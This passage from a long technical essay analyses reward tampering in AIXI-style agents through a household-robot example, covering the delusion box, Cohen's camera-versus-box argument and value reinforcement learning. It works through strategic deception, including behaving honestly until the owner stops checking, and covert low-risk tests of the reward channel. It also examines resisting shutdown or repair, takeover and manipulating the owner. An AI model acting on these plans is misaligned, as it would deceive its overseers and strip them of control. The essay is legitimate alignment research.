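The chance of success may also improve with time. Suppose the robot has a horizon of 1,000 steps, failure is final, and $q$ starts at 0.7. An immediate attempt has an expected reward of 693, which is less than the 800 from honest work. If 200 steps of good service would raise $q$ to 0.95 because the owner stops checking, the robot can collect 160 during those steps and then expect 750.5 from the attempt, for a total of 910.5. The best plan is therefore to work honestly for 200 steps and then seize the signal. During those 200 steps, an observer could not distinguish this robot from one that would never tamper.

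*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues further that if an AI could get far more reward by tampering after a takeover, it might care about reward before the takeover only as a way to avoid suspicion.

### What would kill the agent?

Hard drugs damage the body that a person needs for future pleasure, but bridging two contacts in a receiver does no comparable damage to the robot. After the hack, the reward no longer depends on the state of the flat, but it still depends on the robot running. The robot's motors work, its camera shows the battery gauge, and AIXI can still predict that a dead battery will end its reward, so it has good reason to keep recharging.

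The owner is the most likely danger to the robot. She might notice that it has stopped tidying, then open it up and remove the bridge, or switch it off for good. That would be a serious deterrent, but it depends on a person whom the robot may be able to deceive or frighten. Hutter's argument covers only cases where no manipulable humans are around, so nobody is there to switch the robot off either. The robot would then be deterred only if the hack were dangerous in itself or made it neglect something it needs, which is a weaker deterrent than the owner.

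AIXI would also have to know that the hack is deadly. It cannot learn this by trying, because the lesson would come too late, as Hutter says of flat batteries. It would have to infer the danger from other evidence, such as a warning from its owner. Hutter expects AIXI to listen to and trust a teacher, so a warning might work. But if the warning were false, it would deter AIXI only until AIXI found a better explanation of how its receiver works.

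Finally, the argument depends on how death compares with the other outcomes. Hutter counts death as zero reward from then on, which is bad only because an agent that stays alive gets more than zero. If we subtract 1 from every reward but leave death at 0, rewards for a living agent run from −1 to 0. Honest work then earns −0.2 per step, or −20 over 100 steps. The hack that kills the robot at step 20 earns 0 both before and after death, so the robot should choose the hack. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it reverses the decision because the value of being dead stays the same.

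Hutter has suggested using this effect as a safety measure. According to the condensed transcript in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, a forum thread about a 2024 talk, an agent with negative rewards could perform well while it was below human level but prefer to shut down once it became superhuman. The survival argument would not apply to such an agent, since it would rank death among its best possible outcomes.

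AIXI's mathematics may not even include death. The probabilities in its universal mixture can add up to less than one, and researchers often interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies. *AIXI with general utility functions*, which builds on a 2025 paper co-written with Hutter, argues that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation. It explores treating the missing probability as ignorance instead, in which case the agent may choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. An agent's caution about a hack would then come from not knowing what happens next rather than from a calculated risk of death.

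### The delusion box

Hutter's reference in *One Decade* was to a paper from 2011 that studied these questions more formally. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", which stands for any means by which an agent can change its own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the ordinary world, and the box, which sits between that world and the agent. If the inner environment sends the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

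$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent itself chooses. At each step, the agent's action therefore has two parts: the program for the box, and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, the program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau also assumed that the inner environment cannot read the program. The owner of a robot with such a box would see that it had stopped tidying, but she couldn't look inside the box to find out why.

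They compared four agents, which predict and plan in the same way but want different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to send itself a predictable sequence |
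| Knowledge-seeking | What it will have learned about its environment by a later step | Not consistently |

AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent of this kind. Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. If the agent uses the box, its value is more than $P$, since it gets the full reward of 1 if the box is real. If it does not, they generously allowed it a reward of 1 in every world without a box, so its value is less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

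$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.83 for a robot that earns 0.8 from honest work and about 0.67 for one that earns 0.5, so a controller who gives low scores gives the robot a reason to try the box sooner. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough for $P$ to become as high as necessary. They did not prove that it would discover the box.

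The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence in the box. The value of reaching its goal halves with each step it takes. If the box can produce the right observations in five steps and honest work takes eight, the agent should use the box once it thinks the chance that the box will work is above one in eight. Its goal depends only on what it observes, so forged observations satisfy the goal completely.

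The prediction-seeking agent has a similar shortcut, because it makes mistakes when predicting a complicated world but not when predicting a box that prints the same symbol forever. But the knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself, so it has to let real observations through to rule out more of the possible environments.

This makes the knowledge-seeking agent the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended, but a household couldn't use it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter described a related design by Orseau as completely autonomous, because it needs no reward from anyone. He said it would act like an ideal scientist and would try to preserve itself, because it couldn't learn if it were dead. An early version would have watched white noise on a television forever, because random dots are always new, but a later version can handle randomness.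 Neither version has the goal of keeping the flat tidy or takes into account whether the owner likes having her routines studied.

Ring and Orseau compared the box with drugs, but pointed out a difference that weakens Hutter's analogy. A human addict may lose the ability to think clearly, while the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and receive information about the world, because it needs to replace only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to human addicts, since they have to replace their observations and so blind themselves.

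### An agent that only wants to survive

The agents with the box were immortal and had nothing to lose by using it. Ring and Orseau then made them mortal. They placed the agent's program inside the inner environment, which could read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment ran the program, and the agent could propose changes to it at every step. This removes part of the dualism in AIXI, since something in the world can now damage the agent.

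For comparison, Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at every step where its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent may become extremely timid. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After a while, the agent never takes that action again, even if the action has become harmless.

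They then considered a special case in which the only programs that can run are the reinforcement-learning agent and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action in the world and always sets the box to output 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent always sets the box to give it a reward of 1, so it receives 1 at exactly those steps where its program is intact. The survival agent receives 1 at the same steps. Since the two agents also plan over the same horizon, they have the same best course of action.

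In this case, using the box does not conflict with staying alive. The box gives the agent the maximum reward for every step it survives, so its total reward is the number of steps it survives. The hacked reward therefore gives Ring and Orseau's agent a reason to seek a long life, whereas Hutter's argument assumed that an agent must choose between the two.

The result has limits, which Ring and Orseau partly acknowledge. They present their claims as "statements" with "arguments", and prove them only where they can. The equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to approach the same behavior. The result also depends on what the simpleton does. If this replacement program kept the box at 1, the reward-maximiser would lose nothing by being replaced, but the survival agent would still object. The reward-maximiser protects its own program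 only if its supply of reward depends on it.

Even so, the special case is a realistic worry. A robot that has hacked its reward would try to stop its owner from repairing the receiver or installing a better-behaved program, because either would end the hacked reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws the same conclusion about agents trained to maximise their expected reward. The best policy for such an agent includes preventing humans from switching off its computer or stopping the tampering. The possibility of tampering later is enough to give it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now.

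Hutter seems to have moved towards this view. According to a listener's summary of his 2024 talk in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably wirehead. The summary also reports that he conjectured that such an agent would still protect itself and acquire resources, and invited PhD students to prove or refute this. In the condensed transcript in the same thread, he says only that agents may tamper with their rewards or observations, as humans do when they take drugs. If the summary is accurate, Hutter no longer expects AIXI to resist wireheading, and the drug comparison, previously used to argue that it would resist, now illustrates how it might wirehead.

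The listener, more hopeful, conjectured that a perfect wirehead might change itself until it needed no thought and almost no resources, just a small feedback loop that triggered the reward. That would amount to suicide in eternal bliss, and other people could get on with their lives.

Some designs could settle into doing nothing once their reward is secure, but this is hard to get from AIXI's objective. AIXI adds up reward over its whole horizon, so any chance that the loop stops early lowers the total it expects. A robot that depends on honest scores gives up reward whenever it stops tidying to guard its power supply. Once the box gives a reward of 1 at every step regardless, the robot loses nothing by guarding all the time, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of interruption raises its expected total. It would do nothing only if it was certain that nothing could interrupt it, or if it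 expected that acting would increase the danger.

The owner's safety depends on which route the robot takes. If it has frightened or deceived her into giving it high scores, it needs her to continue, so it has some reason to keep her alive and near the handset. If it controls the signal itself, it doesn't need her scores, and she is one of the few things in the flat that could switch it off.

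## Can the agent learn that the human's approval matters and not the signal?

A robot that has only ever earned its reward by tidying may not realise it can get reward any other way. If it believes that reward comes from a tidy flat or a satisfied owner, it has no reason to touch its receiver, so a designer might hope that teaching it this belief is enough. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a very capable agent may not keep the belief. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. This argument is much less reassuring than Hutter's comparison with hard drugs.

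Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had made this point more briefly in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. The three expected this hypothesis to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually because it is true. But AIXI only drops hypotheses that make wrong predictions, and "reward comes from a satisfied owner" predicts equally well while the owner presses the right keys. The 2022 argument explains what would lead AIXI to favor one hypothesis over the other.

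### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, the lead author, explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent an accurate model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number. The box is always right, so any remaining problem comes from how the number reaches the agent, not from a bad measure of what the designers want.

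The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- **The box hypothesis:** the reward equals the number that the box displays.
- **The camera hypothesis:** the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. Similar hypotheses exist for every other link, such as the number that travels down the wire.

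As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. Bayes' rule then multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step, so the ratio between them never changes:

$$\frac{w(\text{camera} \mid h)}{w(\text{box} \mid h)} = \frac{w(\text{camera})}{w(\text{box})} = 2^{-b}$$

Here $h$ is the history and $b$ is the number of extra bits that the camera hypothesis takes to write down. If $b$ is 10, the box hypothesis starts out 1,024 times as likely as the camera hypothesis, and the ratio is still exactly 1,024 after a million ordinary observations.

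To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent has to make the two numbers differ. It could write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The camera records the paper, the program passes on a 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis.

Every test of this kind favours the hypothesis that places the source of reward closer to the agent, because the agent receives whatever reward comes out of the end of the channel. No experiment could shift the agent's belief back towards the box. If the agent then changed the number in the wire, the result would refute the camera hypothesis too.

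AIXI reaches this conclusion correctly, because its objective is the sum of the numbers it receives, and the box hypothesis makes a false prediction about those numbers. AIXI's formula cannot express the fact that approval matters and the signal does not. At most, AIXI can hold the mistaken belief that the signal always follows approval. Telling it to make the world better wouldn't help, because it would receive the instruction as another observation, and it uses observations only to predict rewards.

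*Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a similar open problem, which is to find an algorithm that could fake its own sensory input but demonstrably pursues a goal about the causes of that input instead. AIXI could work out how to fake its input, but it has no goal about the causes. (The paper uses "proximal" for the intended goal, the reverse of Cohen's usage.)

### The six assumptions

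The argument needs six assumptions to get from the two hypotheses to an agent that seizes control of its reward. The first four lead the agent to run the test, and the last two let it act on the result.

| Assumption | What it does in the argument | Does it hold for AIXI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human | Makes the agent consider the camera hypothesis | Yes, it considers every computable hypothesis |
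| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Gives it a reason to test | Yes, by the standard of its own beliefs |
| 3. It has no very strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis | Keeps the camera hypothesis likely enough to be worth testing | Depends on the task and the programming language |
| 4. Testing is cheap | Makes the test worth its cost | Depends on the surroundings |
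| 5. With enough possible actions, taking over is probably possible | Gives the agent a way to use what it learns | Depends on the surroundings |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one if winning is possible | Means that people will probably fail to stop it | Not guaranteed, since AIXI may have a bad prior |

For the assumption about forming hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar distinction between a simple agent, which may just associate high rewards with actions that satisfy people's goals, and a smarter one, which better understands where the rewards come from.

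Cohen doesn't take rational planning for granted, because he has designed an agent that lacks it in the relevant sense, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that have it. When AIXI plans, it takes into account that its later choices will depend on what it has seen by then. Useful information therefore raises the value of a plan, so AIXI doesn't need a separate drive to experiment.

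The interviewers ask why the agent would take over when it could just seal itself in a room with the camera and the sheet of paper. Cohen replies that a comet might hit. The agent has no reason to save energy unless using it lowers the reward, so it would build comet defences even to reduce the risk of interruption from one in a million to one in ten million. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that the agent could simply edit the memory cell that holds its reward. If it did only that, people would notice and switch it off.

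Cohen doubts that the argument works for agents too weak to take over the world, since people would switch them off if they did anything that looked bad. But this depends on somebody watching, and nobody was there to stop the weak agents in Aslanides's mazes. A household robot would also only need to get the better of one owner, not the whole world, over the period it plans for, which makes the last two assumptions much easier to satisfy.

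Cohen argues that if other AI systems trained with rewards guarded the signal, they would have the same reason to seize their own signals. A more capable agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them as long as they didn't interfere. One interviewer suggests rewarding one of two agents for thwarting the other, which would rule out such a deal. Cohen thinks this would be very unstable, because as soon as people came to distrust one agent, the other would have a huge advantage. This is a reasonable objection to relying on such a pair indefinitely, though it doesn't show that the pair would fail quickly.

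### How much bias would protect the signal?

The weakest assumption is that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis. Cohen says that it may hold for one agent and fail for another, such as an agent that only plays chess. For that agent, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the result that computer reports. The agent would also struggle to test which hypothesis is true, because it can only move pieces.

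How strong the bias needs to be depends on how much the agent stands to gain from a test. Suppose that honest work earns 0.8 per step, and that a test costs one step without reward. If the camera hypothesis turns out to be right, the agent can safely give itself 1 per step from then on. If not, it goes back to work. With a probability $p$ for the camera hypothesis and a horizon of $m$ steps, the test pays when

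$$0.2\,p\,(m-1) > 0.8, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{4}{m-1}$$

An agent that looks five steps ahead should never run this test. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the test is worthwhile once the horizon exceeds 9 steps. If the camera hypothesis is 10 bits longer, the horizon must exceed 4,101 steps, or about eleven years for a robot that receives one score every evening. At 20 bits, it must exceed about 4.2 million steps. Each extra bit roughly doubles the required horizon.

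Hutter's preferred discount makes AIXI look further and further ahead as it gets older, so by this calculation no fixed bias would protect the signal forever. But the calculation leaves out any risk from the test itself. Suppose that with probability $\delta$ the owner catches the robot testing and switches it off for good. Even with an unlimited horizon, the test then pays only if

$$p > \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}$$

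If tampering carries a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, it is worthwhile only if the robot gives the camera hypothesis a probability of more than about 4 per cent. If that hypothesis is 10 bits longer than its rival, a risk of about one in 4,000 is enough to deter the robot, however far ahead it plans.

This exposes a tension in Cohen's argument. He expects people to switch off an agent that does anything suspicious, which is why it would have to take over completely. But the same threat makes testing risky while people are still in charge. He replies that a brilliant agent can usually think of a low-risk experiment, which is plausible in a rich environment. For example, the robot could leave the handset where the cat will walk over it and see whether the cat's score counts, instead of opening its receiver in front of its owner.

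The robot also doesn't have to stop tidying to run the test. It could tidy the flat and bridge the contacts in its receiver. The bridge raises the reward to 1 if reward comes from the receiver, and does nothing if reward really comes from a tidy flat. It is therefore worth adding whenever it takes little effort and is safe, and the robot can learn from the next reward whether it still needs to tidy.

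AIXI may also be deterred by imaginary dangers. Its mixture includes worlds in which covering the camera leads to zero reward forever, and these count towards $\delta$ just as worlds with a watchful owner do. With one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, such worlds could keep AIXI from ever testing, so the argument cannot be proved for every version of AIXI.

**Can designers build in the bias?** One interviewer suggests doing the paper trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count, perhaps by pressing a special button. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis would survive with a small change, which is that the reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He accepts that this complicates the camera hypothesis but not the box hypothesis. With enough such measures, the agent might ignore the camera hypothesis altogether, and he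 would like people to investigate this.

The measure would probably help less than it seems to. If the exception for the button takes 20 bits to write, the first demonstration multiplies the necessary horizon by about a million. But the same exception covers every later demonstration with that button, so a thousand more would add nothing. Once the agent could test the revised hypothesis, it would also have a reason to keep people away from the button.

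For a robot that works among people, the bias may be small to begin with. Cohen argues that an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers can represent the camera hypothesis with little added complexity. It might even be shorter than the box hypothesis. In ordinary physics, a sheet of paper in front of the box blocks the camera's view, but under the box hypothesis the number on the box still reaches the agent, so the program needs an exception to physics.

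Cohen also argues that ruling out reasonable hypotheses makes an agent less capable. One interviewer describes a game in which the agent has to reach a star that has always been at the right-hand edge of the screen. Cohen replies that if the star later appears on the left, a good agent tries either the star or the right-hand edge and quickly corrects itself if wrong. An agent that had already settled on the wrong target would keep failing. This is a good argument against general closed-mindedness, but it is weaker against a bias that affects only hypotheses about the reward channel, which might barely reduce the agent's performance at its ordinary work. Nobody in this exchange explains how to give AIXI such a narrow bias.

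A different objection, that trained systems need not pursue reward at all, doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

### From the camera to the owner

In the household example, a person takes the place of the magic box. Cohen also considers this case, with someone at a computer reporting how satisfied they are. The agent can suppose that its reward comes from the person's satisfaction or from what they enter into the computer, so the ambiguity also arises when a human controls the reward.

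The ambiguity also has more places to arise when a human gives the reward, because several events lead up to it. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes people trying to teach a system about strawberries. One user puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and another sees it, classifies it and presses a button to mark it as a positive example. The users mean the strawberry, but every event in the chain comes with the same positive label. A similar chain leads to the score when an owner rewards a robot for tidying her flat. The flat is tidy, she thinks it is tidy, she is satisfied, she presses a key, and the receiver gets a number. While everything goes well, these events occur together, so the robot can't tell from its rewards which of them matters.

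Each link can also fail, either because the robot interferes with it or by accident:

| Link | How the robot could test it | An accident that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A tidy flat makes the owner think it is tidy | Push the laundry under the bed | She overlooks a spill behind the sofa |
| A satisfied owner enters a high score | Stand in the doorway until she enters a 1 | She means 0.3 but types 0.8 |
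| The score she enters reaches the receiver | Bridge the contacts | A neighbour's radio interferes with the signal |

The accidents matter because the robot can learn from them without giving anything up or risking punishment. Suppose it sees the owner type 0.8 by mistake, hears her say that she meant 0.3, and receives 0.8. If reward follows the key, this reward was certain. A hypothesis that reward follows her satisfaction might allow for errors in 2 per cent of scores, but this reward would then have a probability of at most 0.02. One such slip therefore multiplies the odds of the key hypothesis against the satisfaction hypothesis by at least 50, and two multiply them by at least 2,500, which is more than enough to overcome a bias of 10 bits.

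Cohen's claim that past data fit both hypotheses holds only if nothing surprising has happened yet. That might be true with a camera pointed at a box, but it is unlikely to stay true for long with a person who gets tired, misses things and presses the wrong key. A robot with a human controller may therefore learn, without running an experiment, that approval and reward can differ.

The agent's next action depends on which links it has seen fail. If it has learned that reward follows the key but has never had reason to doubt the radio link, it doesn't yet know that bridging the contacts would work. It can still frighten the owner into pressing the key or press it itself. Both actions would earn reward under the hypothesis in the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues that reward depends on which key someone presses.

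Suppose instead that the designers succeed, and the robot remains convinced that reward comes only from the owner's satisfaction. Cohen points out that an agent with the equivalent belief about the magic box might seek power, but it would use that power to make the world better, because by assumption the box measures how good the world is. He is fairly optimistic about the owner's case too. She might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world, and he thinks that maximising her satisfaction would at least require a pretty good world.

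This is too hopeful, because the robot could also satisfy its owner by hiding the mess, lowering her standards or drugging her. Unlike the magic box, a person can be wrong about the world, and the robot can act directly on her satisfaction. The belief that keeps the robot from tampering with the receiver therefore gives it a reason to manipulate its owner.

Leaving out the score doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what a person does, infers the goal behind those actions and pursues it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen notes that such an agent could form two hypotheses about the recorded actions. The person may have chosen them because they do some good, or because they cause human-like actions to appear in the agent's records. An agent that settled on the second hypothesis would take over the machine that stores the records to make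 sure such actions kept appearing there. Cohen allows that an agent might be more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start than the corresponding one about reward.

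## Does it help to treat the reward as evidence of what the human wants?

AIXI's objective is the reward signal itself. In an alternative called value learning, the agent's objective is what its owner really wants, which it never observes directly, and the reward serves only as evidence of that. This change alone makes little difference, because an agent that treats all its evidence as genuine still gains by forging it. The agent also needs a way to tell genuine evidence from corrupted evidence. Existing proofs show how to do this for faulty sensors under fairly demanding assumptions, but they help much less when the owner's judgement is at fault.

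### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the reward in AIXI's formula with an unknown utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events. The agent has a probability distribution over many such functions. A comment in the forum thread *value learners and wireheading* explains that it updates this distribution on its interaction history. In simplified notation, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

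$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history that might follow the action, and $P(h \mid a)$ is the agent's ordinary prediction of the future. $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given everything that happens in $h$. AIXI has no counterpart to this term, so the designer must supply it.

Almost everything depends on that choice, because the formula scores each possible future using the beliefs the agent would hold at the end of it. The agent can therefore raise the total either by doing what its owner wants or by arranging to believe that she wants something easy. If the rule is that a reward of 1 proves the owner is satisfied, a robot that bridges the contacts in its receiver to produce that reward will conclude that she is satisfied with the flat, whatever state it is in.

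### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt, makes the rule concrete by using the reward as the evidence. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world, including the agent's own equipment. A controller with a true utility function $u^*$ sees this state and gives the inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives $r = d_s(\check r)$, where the delusion function $d_s$ is now part of the state.

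The agent has two separate sets of beliefs:

- $B$ predicts what will happen. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. $B$ allows for tampering, so it predicts that a bridged receiver will read 1.
- $C$ concerns what the controller wants. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the combined probability of all the functions that assign $r$ to state $s$. $C$ ignores tampering.

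When the agent observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that assigns a different number to $s$ and rescales the rest. The value of an action is the utility it expects after this update. Let $\bar u(s,r)$ be the average of $u(s)$ over the surviving functions, weighted by their updated probabilities $C(u \mid s, r)$. Then

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, \bar u(s,r)$$

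Without any further restriction, this agent is AIXI's kind of reward-maximiser again. The functions that survive the update all assign $r$ to $s$, so their average $\bar u(s,r)$ is simply $r$, and the formula becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

which is the expected reward. A robot that bridges its receiver in a messy flat sees a 1, concludes that its owner likes messy flats, and counts the mess as a success. It will do this whenever a plain reward-maximiser would.

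### The consistency condition

The remedy uses a disagreement between the two sets of beliefs. $B$ is almost certain that a bridged receiver will read 1 in a messy flat. If only a tenth of the weight in $C$ belongs to utility functions that give a messy flat a 1, then $C$ puts that reward at 0.1. In a state where nothing distorts the signal, the two should agree. The agent may therefore take an action only if

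$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. The designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering, or to work out from the agent's internal description of the world whether its sensors are intact.

The no-wireheading theorem follows in two steps. For a permitted action, average the agent's later belief in some function $u$ over the rewards it might observe:

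$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u)$$

The condition allows the first step, which replaces $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$. The second step follows from Bayes' rule. If $C$ supplies both the updated beliefs and the probabilities of the rewards, the updated beliefs must average out to the belief the agent started with. So the agent cannot expect a permitted action to shift its beliefs in any particular direction. If we put this result into the formula for value, we get

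$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reward has disappeared. Among its permitted actions, the agent can do better only by reaching states that its present beliefs rate more highly.

The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as a person learns whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside and not by deciding to open it. The condition forbids actions like taping a photograph of a milk carton to the shelf before looking. It is closely related to conservation of expected ethics, a principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), which deals with agents that have a motive to steer how they learn their values.

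Without the condition, an agent told to maximise the last formula directly would have a reason to avoid learning, and in the extreme case to remove its own ability to learn. Its objective would change every time it learned something, and an agent that plans ahead would want its future self to keep pursuing its present objective. The constrained agent plans with the beliefs it will have after the evidence arrives, so learning doesn't conflict with its goals.

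### A chess game with two possible goals

A chess example shows how much the condition matters. The rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, of which $u_1$ is the true one. Both give the neutral position a value of 0, but losing is worth −1 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$, as it might be for a controller who wants to let a child win. The agent gives $u_1$ a probability of 2/3 and $u_2$ 1/3.

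| Action | Reward the agent expects | Value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Without the condition, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under $u_1$, so the agent becomes certain of $u_2$, under which it has done perfectly. The condition rules out this action because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it 1/3. Losing then has an expected utility of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

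The paper adds that the agent would also be allowed to fix its sensor at 0, or to swap 1 and −1. By the paper's definition, both are allowed in the neutral position, but neither is allowed after a loss. Under $C$, a reward of 0 is impossible after a loss, and the swap would make a reward of 1 twice as likely as $C$ predicts. The theorem still holds, since it covers only actions that meet the condition. But if the two utility functions were equally likely, the swap would meet the condition. The agent would gain nothing from the swap in this model, but if it happened anyway, the agent would learn the opposite of what its controller wanted.

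Everitt and his co-author also built a toy model in which the agent can go directly to any of 20 states. Each state combines one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor: honest, inverted, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. There are seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. The inverted sensor usually failed the test because the agent's prior was lopsided, which agrees with the calculation for the chess game.

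### Where does the second belief come from?

The experiment worked because its designers gave the agent two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate. In such a state, $B$'s probability for each reward must equal the total weight of the utility functions that assign that reward. This gives the designers equations for the unknown weights in $C$. With seven rewards and ten utility functions, one state gives too few equations, but two well-chosen states give enough.

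The main unsolved problem in the proposal is how to make $B$ and $C$ agree in every state with an honest sensor. The theorem assumes that they do, but nobody has shown how to ensure this for a realistic agent. A designer could derive $B$ from $C$, but would then have to specify how every state of the world distorts the reward. A designer who could do that could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward directly and wouldn't need the assumption. For an agent like AIXI, the natural choice would be one universal mixture over environments and another over computable utility functions. Nobody knows whether the two can be made consistent, or how much small disagreements would matter. The set of candidate utility functions must also exclude any that value a deluded sensor for its own sake.

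### Can the model include a persuaded owner?

Securing the reward equipment does not stop an agent from manipulating the person who gives the rewards. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe a robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that responds only to her fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot takes her vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever she gives less than the maximum reward. They also imagine an agent that drugs its supervisor into approving of everything, and one that gives its supervisor false memories of a good deed it has not yet been rewarded for.

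Value reinforcement learning, as defined, rules out the case of the owner of the records. It assumes that the controller emits $\check r = u^*(s)$, so whatever she emits is by definition the true utility of the state. If she enters a 1 because she is afraid for her records, the model implies that she likes having them held hostage.

A broader reading avoids this. Let $\check r$ be the score she would give if she saw everything and felt free to answer honestly, and let $d_s$ include every distortion between that judgement and the robot's program, including those in her own head. This is allowed because $d_s$ can be any function, and the consistency condition then rules out some deception. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to a utility function under which a flat is worth 1 only if it is tidy, and 0.1 to one under which it only has to look tidy. The robot knows that its owner never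 looks under the bed, so if it pushes the laundry there, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. $C$ assigns it only 0.1, so the condition rules out the action, even though nobody has told the robot that it would be deceptive. The condition would rule out a threat in the same way.

People also make mistakes that the robot did not cause. The paper assumes that the reward is honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, which is reasonable for a radio link but not for a person. Suppose the owner overlooks a spill behind the sofa and enters a 1. If the robot keeps applying the same update rule, it permanently discards every utility function that gives 0 to a flat with a spill, including the correct one. After this one mistake, the robot is certain that a flat only has to look tidy. $C$ therefore assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 for hidden laundry, just as $B$ does, so hiding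 the laundry passes the test. A softer rule that allowed for errors would slow this down, but the designer would have to know when the owner tends to make them.

An owner whose wishes change is harder still to model. The robot might argue her into sincerely preferring an untidy flat. A single fixed $u^*$ cannot represent that she wanted one thing before the argument and another after it. Including her opinions in the state doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to decide which opinions should count.

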